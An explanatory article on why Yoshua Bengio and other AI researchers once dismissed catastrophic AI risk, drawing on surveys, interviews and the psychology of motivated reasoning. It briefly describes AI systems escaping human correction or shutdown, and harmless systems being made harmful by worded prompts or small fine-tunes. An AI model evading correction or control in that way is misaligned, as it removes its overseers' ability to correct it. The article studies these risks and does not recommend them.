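# AI researchers who say motivated reasoning made them dismiss catastrophic risk

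## Who changed their minds about AI risk in 2023, and what they had believed

In the spring of 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, began to warn publicly that it could lead to catastrophe. For most of their careers, both had thought this was unlikely. Bengio has since said that wanting to feel good about his research helped keep him from looking at the danger. Hinton says he feels regret but not guilt. Yann LeCun, the third scientist usually named with them, did not change his mind.

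The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. A neural network is made of layers of simple computing units joined by weighted connections, and a "deep" network has many layers. The network learns its task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into the right output, such as the label "cat".

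According to ACM (2019), the professional society that gives the award, the laureates belonged to a small group that still believed in neural networks in the early 2000s, when most of the field doubted them. They also know one another's work first-hand, since LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs from the early 1990s. By early 2023, Bengio was a professor in Montreal and headed Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning, while Hinton worked at Google and LeCun at Meta, Facebook's parent company. It is unlikely that they disagree about risk because only one of them understands the technology.

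Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. People might cause such harm by misusing AI, for instance to make a weapon, or AI systems might cause it through their own behaviour. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Concern is greatest about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

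Dismissing catastrophic AI risk means treating it as too unlikely or too distant to affect one's work, which a researcher can do without ever arguing against it. A convert is a researcher who once dismissed the risk and now warns of it. Worried researchers believe the risk deserves urgent action, and unworried researchers believe it does not. All converts are worried, but many worried researchers never dismissed the risk. Bengio sees motivated reasoning in his own past, meaning that wanting a certain conclusion changes which evidence people seek or how strictly they test it, usually without their noticing.

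### The common view before 2023

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio described what he had believed until then and what many colleagues still believed. Human-level AI seemed possible to them but "decades to centuries away", and they expected society to gain large benefits from AI well before any danger arrived. The systems in their own laboratories were so incompetent compared with humans that it was hard to feel threatened. Safety research also seemed premature to them, because human-level systems would probably work quite differently from current ones, and it was unclear how to design safeguards for a machine whose principles nobody knew.

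The belief that benefits will come first assumes that AI will be useful for a long period before it becomes dangerous. The belief that safety work is premature assumes that dangerous systems are far enough off to rest on unknown principles. Both depend largely on the timing estimate, so shortening it to ten years or so weakens them even if no one has refuted either one separately.

Bengio wrote this from memory, after he had changed his mind, but older documents largely support his account. None of the three laureates mentioned catastrophic risk when Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, interviewed them together about their prize. Bengio said that "we are far from human-level AI", and his social concern was which countries and companies would end up with the know-how and the wealth. LeCun thought that scaling up current methods would not be enough and that the field needed new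 paradigms. Hinton emphasized scale more, saying that neural networks improve automatically with more data and a faster computer. When the interviewer asked what people were not discussing enough, Hinton said it was what neural networks reveal about the brain, and Bengio agreed.

Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2040, but the sample leaned towards enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a specialty whose members might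 well expect early success. The median among the most cited authors was 2050.

Later surveys sampled working machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, about a fifth of those invited. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The small group who had also taken part in the earlier survey moved their estimate later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant. Respondents in 2019 were also markedly optimistic about how such machines would affect society.

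So the typical forecast shortly before ChatGPT put capable machines about forty years away, at the near end of Bengio's "decades to centuries". One figure from Müller and Bostrom fits less well with the view that they were far off. Asked when the chance of such machines would reach 10 percent, the most cited researchers gave a median date of 2024, little more than a decade after they answered. This group had 29 people, and the question was about capable machines rather than catastrophe. Still, people whose best guess is late can also see a fair chance of a much earlier date, and on those numbers the best guess alone was a poor reason to dismiss the subject.

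### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Bengio says he first looked for its failures and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, he was no longer satisfied with that conclusion. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he and many others had not expected.

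In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which reasoned visibly better than its predecessor. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly added computing power, training time and data. If so, this cast doubt on the old assumption that human-level AI would need quite different methods. He had also spent more than two years working on a new way of training large networks that might supply the reasoning ability they still lacked. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

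His first public step was to sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which dates it to 22 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They cited works including *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both of whom had argued for years that advanced AI might escape human control.

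Bengio signed the open letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The reasons he gave at the press conference were mostly that powerful tools can have negative uses and that society was not prepared for them. He also said six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. He gave more attention to loss of control in an essay later that year, where he reports reading more of the safety literature and concluding that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He changed his mind over a winter and a spring, and no single event caused it.

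Hinton did not sign the pause letter, but he shortened his AI forecast in the same months. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, quotes a March CBS interview in which Hinton said he had until quite recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. In an interview published by the *New York Times* on 1 May, he said he was leaving Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He said companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

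Hinton also gave Bengio a reason to think that AI would not stay at human level once it got there. In a talk at Cambridge that May, he argued that digital machines have advantages over brains because they calculate exactly and can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Bengio illustrated the difference by noting that speech carries about 39 bits per second. If Hinton is right, a machine that worked by the same principles as human intelligence would exceed it almost automatically, so superintelligence would arrive at nearly the same time as human-level AI.

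On 30 May the two men signed the same one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the statement, which calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the dangers and remedies could all sign. A signature therefore shows that someone took the possibility of extinction seriously, but not how likely they thought it was or how they came to that view.

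LeCun had not signed, and neither had any of Meta's leaders. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he granted that the performance of large language models had surprised people in the field, himself included. But he considered the models an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level intelligence, and he called fears that AI threatens human existence "preposterous".

### Where the three stand in late 2026

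Bengio's current view is in the headline of a CBS News article from 24 November 2026, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Four days earlier, Hinton warned that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that AI taking over the world is science fiction, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

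Forlini (2026) observes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Some other senior researchers are not deeply concerned either. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that its dominance of public debate does harm.

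Judging by the dates alone, the researchers who changed their minds in 2023 may simply have revised a forecast after a surprising result. LeCun may have kept his view because he interpreted the same result differently. But Bengio says that even before the surprise, a wish had distorted his judgement without his noticing. His account raises the question of what this implies about the judgement of other experts, both those who disagree with him today and those who agree.

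## What Bengio says kept him from taking the risk seriously

On 31 May 2023, the day after Bengio and Hinton signed the extinction statement, the BBC published an interview headlined "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio began his essay of 12 August by rejecting that headline, writing that he had never said this to the BBC or any other media. He wrote that he had instead said the situation is emotionally hard for people inside the field, especially for someone who, like him, has built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society and science.

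Other outlets quoted a sentence from the BBC interview that Bengio does not mention in his essay. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he said "You could say I feel lost", and added that one has to keep going and encourage others to think. *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* (Landymore) includes the same sentence. Neither outlet quotes him on what he felt lost about, and the link to his life's work appears only in the journalists' own wording. His denial is accurate about the headline as a whole, although he apparently did use the word "lost".

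Both outlets also put regret in their headlines, but the remarks they report are milder. Pringle quotes Bengio making a comparison with climate change. People have put a lot of carbon into the atmosphere, he says, and it would be better if they hadn't, but the question is what they can do now. Landymore reports him as saying that he would have put safety before usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop, which expresses regret about misjudging the pace. In the essay, Bengio explained that he had been in the middle of changing his mind about whether his work to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence still matched his values. He described how painful this was, but he had not yet said that the same pain had stopped him from changing his mind earlier.

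### The August 2023 essay

The essay is still his fullest written account, and in much of it he explains his past views by what he believed, not what he wanted. From the start of his research career in 1986, he looked for the principles of intelligence and hoped that a few simple ones might explain it, as in physics. He gave no thought to dual use, the possibility of using the same research for good or harm, because his work was purely academic and its results seemed so far from human abilities. He now thinks this was "wrong and short-sighted". He writes that he had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands.

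Bengio started to think about AI's effects on society when companies took up deep learning, roughly a decade before the essay. He worked on uses in medicine and against climate change, and on biases that could lead to discrimination. Discussions he began with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. He clearly cared about harm, but these were mostly harms that rules could reduce while the research went on as before. Loss of control was different because it made the goal of the research look dangerous.

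Bengio knew that argument by 2019 at the latest, when he read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He says he understood it "intellectually, but had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was good for science and society on balance, given some adjustments such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He thought existential concerns deserved attention but would become relevant only in a distant future. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe.

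Bengio's phrase about looking the other way is the closest he comes in the essay to saying that a wish distorted his judgement, since a person who looks the other way must have some idea that there is something to see. But he puts "somehow" in front of the phrase and then immediately lists the reasons he had at the time, beginning with his belief that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. Given that belief, it was not absurd to leave the subject to others. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own work on giving deep learning the ability to reason deliberately.

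Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he does not describe this as defensive. He had spent years working on deliberate reasoning, so it would be natural for him to test a new system for it, though someone who hoped to find it lacking would do the same. The failures did not reassure him for long. As he came to expect human-level AI sooner, he also noticed how easily people could make a harmless-looking system harmful, using carefully worded instructions or a little extra training on a small amount of data. AutoGPT, a program released that spring, showed that a chatbot could become an agent that pursues goals on the internet. These are ordinary reasons for concern, based on new evidence about what the technology could do and how soon.

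Bengio discusses motive in detail only after telling all this. He writes that changing one's view is hard because it means questioning the value of one's work and of oneself. Most people want to see themselves as fundamentally good, and doing so gives them energy for their work. The thought that their work may have contributed to something very destructive is painful, so they tend to brush it aside or look for "comfort in reassuring arguments". On some days he wished he could do that himself and live as he had before 2023.

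Bengio wrote this passage in the present tense and mostly about "us". It describes a pressure on anyone who faces the conclusion, as he was doing when he wrote it. He does not say that the same pressure explains why Russell's book had so little effect on him in 2019, though a reader could easily infer it.

Bengio thinks researchers who worry about the risk can be biased too, and he expects that biases still affect his own thinking. He asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He mentions confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and self-serving bias (favouring conclusions that suit oneself). He considers it equally closed-minded to be certain of doom and to ridicule other people's worries as science fiction.

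He also compares the disagreement among researchers to differences between machine learning models, which involve no motive. Several models can each fit the same data as well as possible and still make very different predictions about cases the data do not cover. Researchers who each commit to one picture of an uncertain future may differ in the same way.

In late August he told TIME that the shock was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He called his reaction to ChatGPT "visceral", which doesn't quite match the essay, where he starts by testing the system and grows more concerned over months, though TIME adds that he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. He also said that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other.

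### How motive moved to the front

In mid-2024, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* replied one by one to the reasons people give for not worrying. He still explained his own past view by a forecast, saying that, like most AI researchers, he had not expected abilities such as ChatGPT's for decades. He raised psychology when discussing companies, writing that because future risks are so uncertain, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. He promised to discuss psychological factors in a future post.

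That July he repeated the wish in *Yoshua Bengio*, a TIME interview with Pillay (2024). He does not seem to have published such an essay by December 2026, so his later thoughts on the subject are spread across interviews, a talk and a letter.

When Pillay asked why humanity had held back from geoengineering, for example, but not from AI, Bengio answered that people are very good at "cognitive dissonance". By this he meant holding inconsistent beliefs when it helps them reach their goals, save face, protect their egos, fit into groups or compete with opponents. (Psychologists usually use the term for the discomfort that such inconsistency causes.) This list is broader than the one in the essay, which was mostly about self-worth. Fitting into groups could well have mattered in his case, since most of the field thought the danger remote before 2023. But Bengio was talking about how people behave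 collectively, and he did not say which of these motives had been his.

By April 2025, Bengio was explaining his change of mind differently. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), a talk put online by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, he said he had already known some of the safety arguments from books and conversations but "didn't take it seriously" until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He had been a "huge proponent" of the benefits of AI and had assumed that scientific advances should always be positive. He said academics find it very hard to digest that this may be false.

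He used the phrase "motivated cognition" in the same talk, but only about people in general. He argued that current AI systems cannot be relied on for honest answers because they learn to predict what people would write, and people may bias their answers without knowing it.

Nine months later, Bengio applied the idea to himself when talking to Goldman (2026) for *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*. Discussing the pressure on the leading AI companies to see their own work as beneficial, he said, "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," and explained that people do not even let certain thoughts arise if they threaten "who we think we are". Goldman adds, partly in paraphrase, that Bengio had experienced his own research this way until he thought about his children's future and it "exploded in my face".

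The effect Bengio described to Goldman is stronger than anything he described in 2023. By his own account, reading Russell's book in 2019 did make him think about losing control, and he followed its argument but failed to connect it with his own work. What he told Goldman fits better with another admission in the essay, that he had never asked himself whether some knowledge could be dangerous.

Bengio gave his most direct answers in April 2026, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that runs a podcast. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had told the *New York Times* in 2019 that worries about loss of control were "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio said he had not used those words. Wiblin then thought the word had been "ridiculous", and that it might have referred only to the scenario in the *Terminator* films. Bengio thought so too, and pointed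 out that the films involve time travel.

Bengio corrected the quotation but conceded the larger point. He told Wiblin that he had said such things mainly because he had been "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was very far off and that society would enjoy the benefits well before then.

Bengio also said he had known about the risk of losing control of AI for more than a decade. He had read some of the safety literature besides Russell's book, and one of his students, David Krueger, had talked to him about the risk. The 2023 essay lists Krueger in its acknowledgements but does not mention that he had tried to interest Bengio in the danger. Bengio said he had paid so little attention because he was working on making AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He added that it was not about money. Wiblin asked whether he really thought wanting to feel good about his work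 was the reason in his case, and he said yes.

Bengio's career makes it plausible that money was not the main reason. According to TIME, he stayed at university while most of his peers left for the higher salaries and larger computers in industry, although Pringle notes that he had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM. But a professor can have a great deal at stake in research without owning shares in it. If the research turned out to be dangerous, he stood to lose the belief that he had spent more than thirty years on something good.

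In the same interview he described the cause as an "unconscious movement towards thoughts that make us feel good". He thought it affected many people, though not always. He also said that people rarely think about a danger they cannot see when they look outside, as with climate change, and that those who have said in public that things will be fine find it hard to back down because they want to feel good about what they said.

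Wiblin asked Bengio what he would tell someone who now thinks as he did in 2019. Bengio advised them to put aside their earlier beliefs and read the evidence, saying that many machine-learning researchers have never looked at the relevant papers. He himself had read a whole book on the subject and carried on as before, but he stressed that much of the experimental evidence dates from the last couple of years, so today's reader has more to go on than he did.

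His bluntest and most recent statement is *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. The news site Transformer published it on 8 October 2026. Bengio writes that he "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the possibility that his life's work could do harm. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. With ChatGPT, he writes, the "cognitive dissonance became too much", and here he uses the term in its usual sense.

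Three years earlier Bengio had objected to a headline about his life's work, and now he chose that phrase himself. He also had a reason to put the matter strongly, because he was urging employees who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies, and admitting that he had once made the mistake he sees in others helps that appeal. But he had told Wiblin much the same in the spring, in answer to a sceptical question.

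The facts Bengio reports are nearly the same in the letter and the essay, but he connects them differently. In both, he wrongly believed that the danger was remote, took comfort in other people's work on safety, and heard warnings without acting on them. In the 2023 account, he was unworried because human-level AI seemed far away, and so he went on feeling good about his work. In the 2026 account, he wanted to feel good about his work, and telling himself that human-level AI was far away helped him do so.

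Bengio also describes a faster change of mind in the later versions. In the essay, his concern "gradually grew" over a winter and a spring. In the letter, ChatGPT comes out and "at that moment" he feels he has no choice. Some of the difference is probably compression, since he gave the later versions in conversation or in a few paragraphs of an appeal. He may also have come to understand himself better, or just to tell the story differently. Which of these is likelier depends on how well people can tell why they held a belief.

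### His children and grandchild

When Bengio wrote the essay, he had a 20-month-old grandson who, he wrote, was very present in his thoughts. He could neither rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities nor ignore his feelings for the boy and for the many other people whose lives might be at stake. He says this late in the essay, after explaining how new evidence and reading changed his mind. He presents his love for his grandson as a reason to keep facing the danger, rather than as what first made him see it.

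By April 2025, Bengio was crediting love of his children for his change of mind. He said in a talk that it had forced him to go against his previous beliefs, and that "love, not fear" had made him decide to give the rest of his life to reducing the risks.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when an emotion leads people to do the wrong thing, reason alone is too weak to stop most of them, and they need another emotion to counter the first. He attributed this idea to Buddhists. In his case, the wish to feel good about his work had led him to ignore the risk, and love of his children countered that wish. He said he could not have lived with himself if he had gone on after ChatGPT without doing something.

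People usually do more about a possible danger if it threatens someone they care about, so love for his children and grandchild could easily have changed what Bengio did. He seems to mean that it also changed what he believed, by removing an obstacle to taking the risk seriously. Loving them was not evidence that AI is dangerous, but he already knew that neural networks are very hard to control, especially when developers train them by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for reaching a goal. Once he was thinking about his children, he could no longer hide from himself where this might lead.

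But love alone cannot explain the change. He was already a father when he read Russell's book, and it did not change his course. By early 2023 he had a grandchild and expected human-level AI much sooner. In the talk he recalled thinking that his children and grandchild "might not have a life in 10, 20 years", a thought that makes little sense to someone who expects human-level AI in a century. Even where he describes emotion as the main cause, his new forecast had already placed the danger within his family's lifetime.

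Bengio told Wiblin that for a while he hoped somebody would have an answer that reassured him, and he talked to people who thought all would be well. The conversations helped him understand the arguments but did not convince him. He still says he may be wrong and hopes he is.

Bengio says he was very anxious at first, and that deciding to do something about the risk relieved his anxiety. He recommends that others also go back to "feeling good about our actions" by choosing actions that make a good outcome a little more likely. Evidently he still wants to feel good about his work, and now gets that feeling from trying to make AI safe. He told Wiblin that he does not know why love had this effect on him and does not have it on everyone.

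## Motivated reasoning told apart from other ways of being wrong

Bengio now calls his old mistake motivated reasoning, but much of what he describes could happen to someone with no preference about the answer. People can misjudge how fast a technology will advance without wanting it to be slow, or miss a question without wanting to avoid it. Whether the term fits him depends on how people's wishes can affect their beliefs, which psychologists disputed for a long time.

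In the 1970s, critics pointed out that people might reach flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions fitted what they already believed, and the experiments of the time could not rule this out. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence again and proposed a mechanism. She defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. People who want to be accurate, whatever the answer, tend to think harder and rely less on first impressions. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to how people reason when they want a particular answer.

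### What a wish can do to a belief

Students who want to believe that they will succeed at university may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic life. The memories can be real and the theory sensible. The wish has affected only which memories and theories come to mind, and the students do not notice because they never see what they would have recalled if they had wanted the opposite answer. Kunda argued that such people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

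Wanting something to be true can also change how much proof a person demands. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, which Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side was harder on the methods of the study it disliked, and gave respectable reasons, such as too small a sample or a missing control. In a follow-up, the bias disappeared when researchers asked people how they would have judged the study if it had found the opposite, but not when they told people to be objective.

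Evidence limits how far motivated reasoning can change a belief. Kunda and her co-workers led some extraverts to believe that introversion helps people succeed. These extraverts then rated themselves as less extraverted than others did, but they still considered themselves extraverts. A wish can therefore shift a belief most when the evidence leaves a wide range of answers open. In 2019, for example, a researcher could reasonably have said that human-level AI was thirty years away or a hundred.

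Kunda could not say how much a wish affects reasoning after the first step. It might only lead people to ask "Is what I want true?", and their ordinary habit of looking for cases that fit a hypothesis would then lead them to the answer they want. Or it might keep them asking hostile questions about unwelcome evidence until they find a fault. She also left out most studies of which information people choose to look at, but Bengio includes even thoughts that people do not let arise. "Motivated reasoning" in its usual sense covers selecting both information and thoughts.

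Scientific training does not make anyone immune to motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people form beliefs about science, explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can influence slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found this in expert scientists. Kunda suspected that wanting to be accurate might make matters worse for someone who also wants a particular answer, because thinking harder can produce a better justification. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

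### Where cognitive dissonance comes in

Bengio also speaks of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people relieve it by changing one of the beliefs. Two years later, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then describe it to someone else as enjoyable and exciting. When asked afterwards for their own opinion, they rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while people who had not had to praise it rated it −0.45.

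Later researchers found that contradiction alone was not enough to change people's attitudes. According to Kunda, people in such experiments change their attitudes only if they freely chose to do something whose bad consequences they could foresee, so that they risk looking foolish or bad in their own eyes. They don't change their attitudes if they take a tranquilliser first or have another way to feel good about themselves. She concluded that dissonance in these experiments is essentially a wish not to be a fool, and that people satisfy it by the same selective reasoning they use for any other wish. Motivated reasoning is therefore one way to relieve dissonance, which supplies the motive.

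This matches the motive Bengio describes, to think well of his work and himself, but it makes his account harder to apply to the years before 2023. A researcher who sincerely believed that the danger was a century away would have foreseen no bad consequences of his work, and so would have had little dissonance to relieve. If dissonance kept Bengio from looking at the risk, he must already have half suspected that the warnings applied to him. That is possible, since he has said that he had known about the danger for more than a decade.

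His work on the social effects of AI also gave him another way to feel good about himself. If the finding about self-image carries over to a career, this work might have let him go on without refuting the argument about losing control or acting on it. That is speculation, but it would explain why he remembers agreeing with so much of what Russell wrote.

### A strip of paper and a threat of electric shock

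In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how people treat conclusions they do not like. Another psychologist, Daniel Gilbert, describes the best known in a passage reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip, which was ordinary paper and never changed colour, and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not.

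Everyone therefore saw the same thing, and only its meaning differed. People for whom green would have been good news waited much longer before accepting that the test had finished. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test and rated it as less accurate. In another experiment, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student, one at a time, and could stop once they had decided how intelligent he was. They stopped sooner if they disliked him than if they liked him.

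These people differed in when they stopped looking, and none of them had to invent anything. But a preference need not have played any part in the medical experiment. Students generally believe, usually with good reason, that they are healthy, and it makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Kunda raised this explanation about earlier studies of the same fictitious deficiency.

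Kunda's own 1987 caffeine study deals with this objection better. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, although men who drink a lot of coffee presumably start with much the same beliefs about it as women who do. The difference among women also vanished when the article described the risks as minor. Heavy consumers were more skeptical only when they had something serious to lose, which suggests that their skepticism came from wanting the article to be wrong rather than from their prior beliefs.

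Experimenters can control the stakes more easily by using a threat that they can attach to anything. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments of this kind, with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers could not prevent the shock, and they could win money by being right, so their best course was to report what they had seen.

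Participants identified the harmless tilt correctly 72.3 percent of the time and the dangerous tilt 68.6 percent of the time. Because each tilt was the dangerous one in turn, a preference for left or right cannot explain the gap. Three online experiments instead used the threat of losing money, with tasks such as judging whether an array held more red or blue dots. The gap appeared in all three, ranging from about 4 to 17 percentage points. Across the four experiments, people identified 78.1 percent of the harmless patterns correctly and 69.8 percent of the threatening ones.

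The experiment with the largest gap also included neutral trials, in which people could lose nothing. When a correct answer could earn them £8, the same people, judging the same sort of evidence, were right 71.2 percent of the time on neutral trials but only 60.3 percent of the time on patterns that threatened a loss.

Paying people more for accuracy hardly reduced their wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues raised the reward by as much as 200 times. People took longer and reported concentrating more, but in the first three experiments they were just as wishful. The higher reward helped only in the dot task, where people could get better evidence by counting, and mainly among those who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed hardly any bias. In every experiment, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to make out.

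Earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking had given mixed results, and Engelmann and colleagues thought this might be because most had offered people something to gain. Their fifth experiment compared gains with losses directly. When people faced possible losses, there was a gap in accuracy of about 14 points. When the same payments were gains, the effect reversed, and people were about 5 points less accurate on patterns that would have earned them money. Bengio usually describes his motive as wanting to feel good about his work, but he also describes a dread of having done harm, which would have been the stronger influence if these results are a guide.

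The comparison with Bengio is loose, because a glimpse of a tilted pattern has little in common with an opinion held for decades. People also differ a good deal. Those who were wishful in one half of the trials tended to be wishful in the other, while a minority leaned consistently towards the worse outcome. The experiments do establish that a threat can bias judgement even when the person gains nothing by it and is worse off for the error. They also show that a wish can lead to the right answer, since hoping the pattern was harmless made people more accurate when it was.

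### The same dismissal without the wish

A researcher could have dismissed catastrophic AI risk in 2019 through an honest mistake, without motivated reasoning. Evidence sometimes misleads people who weigh it fairly, and the weakness of AI programs at the time may have done so. An honest mistake is one that people who did not care about the answer would also have made.

A person may also never ask the question. Most people have no opinion on most of the risks their work might carry, because the subject has not come up or they are busy. They have no conclusion for a wish to distort, although a wish can help keep the subject from coming up.

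Someone may also accept an argument and not act on it. A smoker who finds fault with every study of lung cancer may be engaged in motivated reasoning, but one who accepts the studies and keeps smoking holds the correct belief and fails to change their behaviour to match. The same is true of a scientist who agrees that a technology may one day escape control but keeps working to improve it.

People also follow their colleagues. If hundreds of able researchers think a danger is remote, their agreement is evidence, and a newcomer can reasonably give it weight. But many of them may be relying on one another in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments. If a few influential people originally held the view because it was comfortable, others can pick it up without wanting it to be true. Conformity starts to become motivated reasoning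 when someone adopts a view for fear of looking foolish, because then they do want it to be true.

A wish affected someone's conclusion if the same person, with the same evidence but nothing at stake, would have concluded otherwise. The evidence includes everything within the person's reach, not just what they looked at, since a wish can also keep people from looking. In laboratory versions of this comparison, Kunda's men and the neutral trials of Engelmann and colleagues are the cases with nothing at stake.

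Outside a laboratory, the test has two weaknesses. First, a wish and an honest reason can each be enough to produce the same belief. Removing the wish then leaves the belief unchanged, so the test shows no difference even though the person was also fooling themselves. Second, the comparison person may be hard to imagine. Bengio's stake is the decades he spent on neural networks, and nobody could acquire his knowledge of them without a similar investment.

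### Feynman and Yudkowsky

The test can also be applied to earlier confessions, such as the physicist Richard Feynman's. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a BBC interview from 1981, he explained that he had joined the American project to build an atomic bomb because Germany might build one first. That reason disappeared when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but he went on working and it never occurred to him to reconsider. He said "I simply didn't think" and called this immoral.

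Feynman's own account is better described as never asking whether the reason for the project still applied than as motivated reasoning. He does not mention any comforting argument, or any evidence that he explained away. He describes a group of people working very hard together on something they had decided to do, who naturally kept trying to make it succeed. An outsider who knew about the project and the reason for it would probably have seen at once that the reason no longer applied, so the no-stake test seems to point to a motive. But an outsider would not have been absorbed in the work either, so the test cannot show whether Feynman's stake or his absorption in the work mattered.

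Someone inside the project could ask the question, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did. He had joined for the same reason as Feynman, but he kept checking whether it still held, and he left in late 1944 after concluding that Germany would not get the bomb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's confession is closer to Bengio's subject. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who, as a teenager in the 1990s, wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to do so. He later became one of the first people to argue at length that superintelligence could destroy humanity, and he explained the change in a series of 2008 blog posts, including *That Tiny Note of Discord* and *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*.

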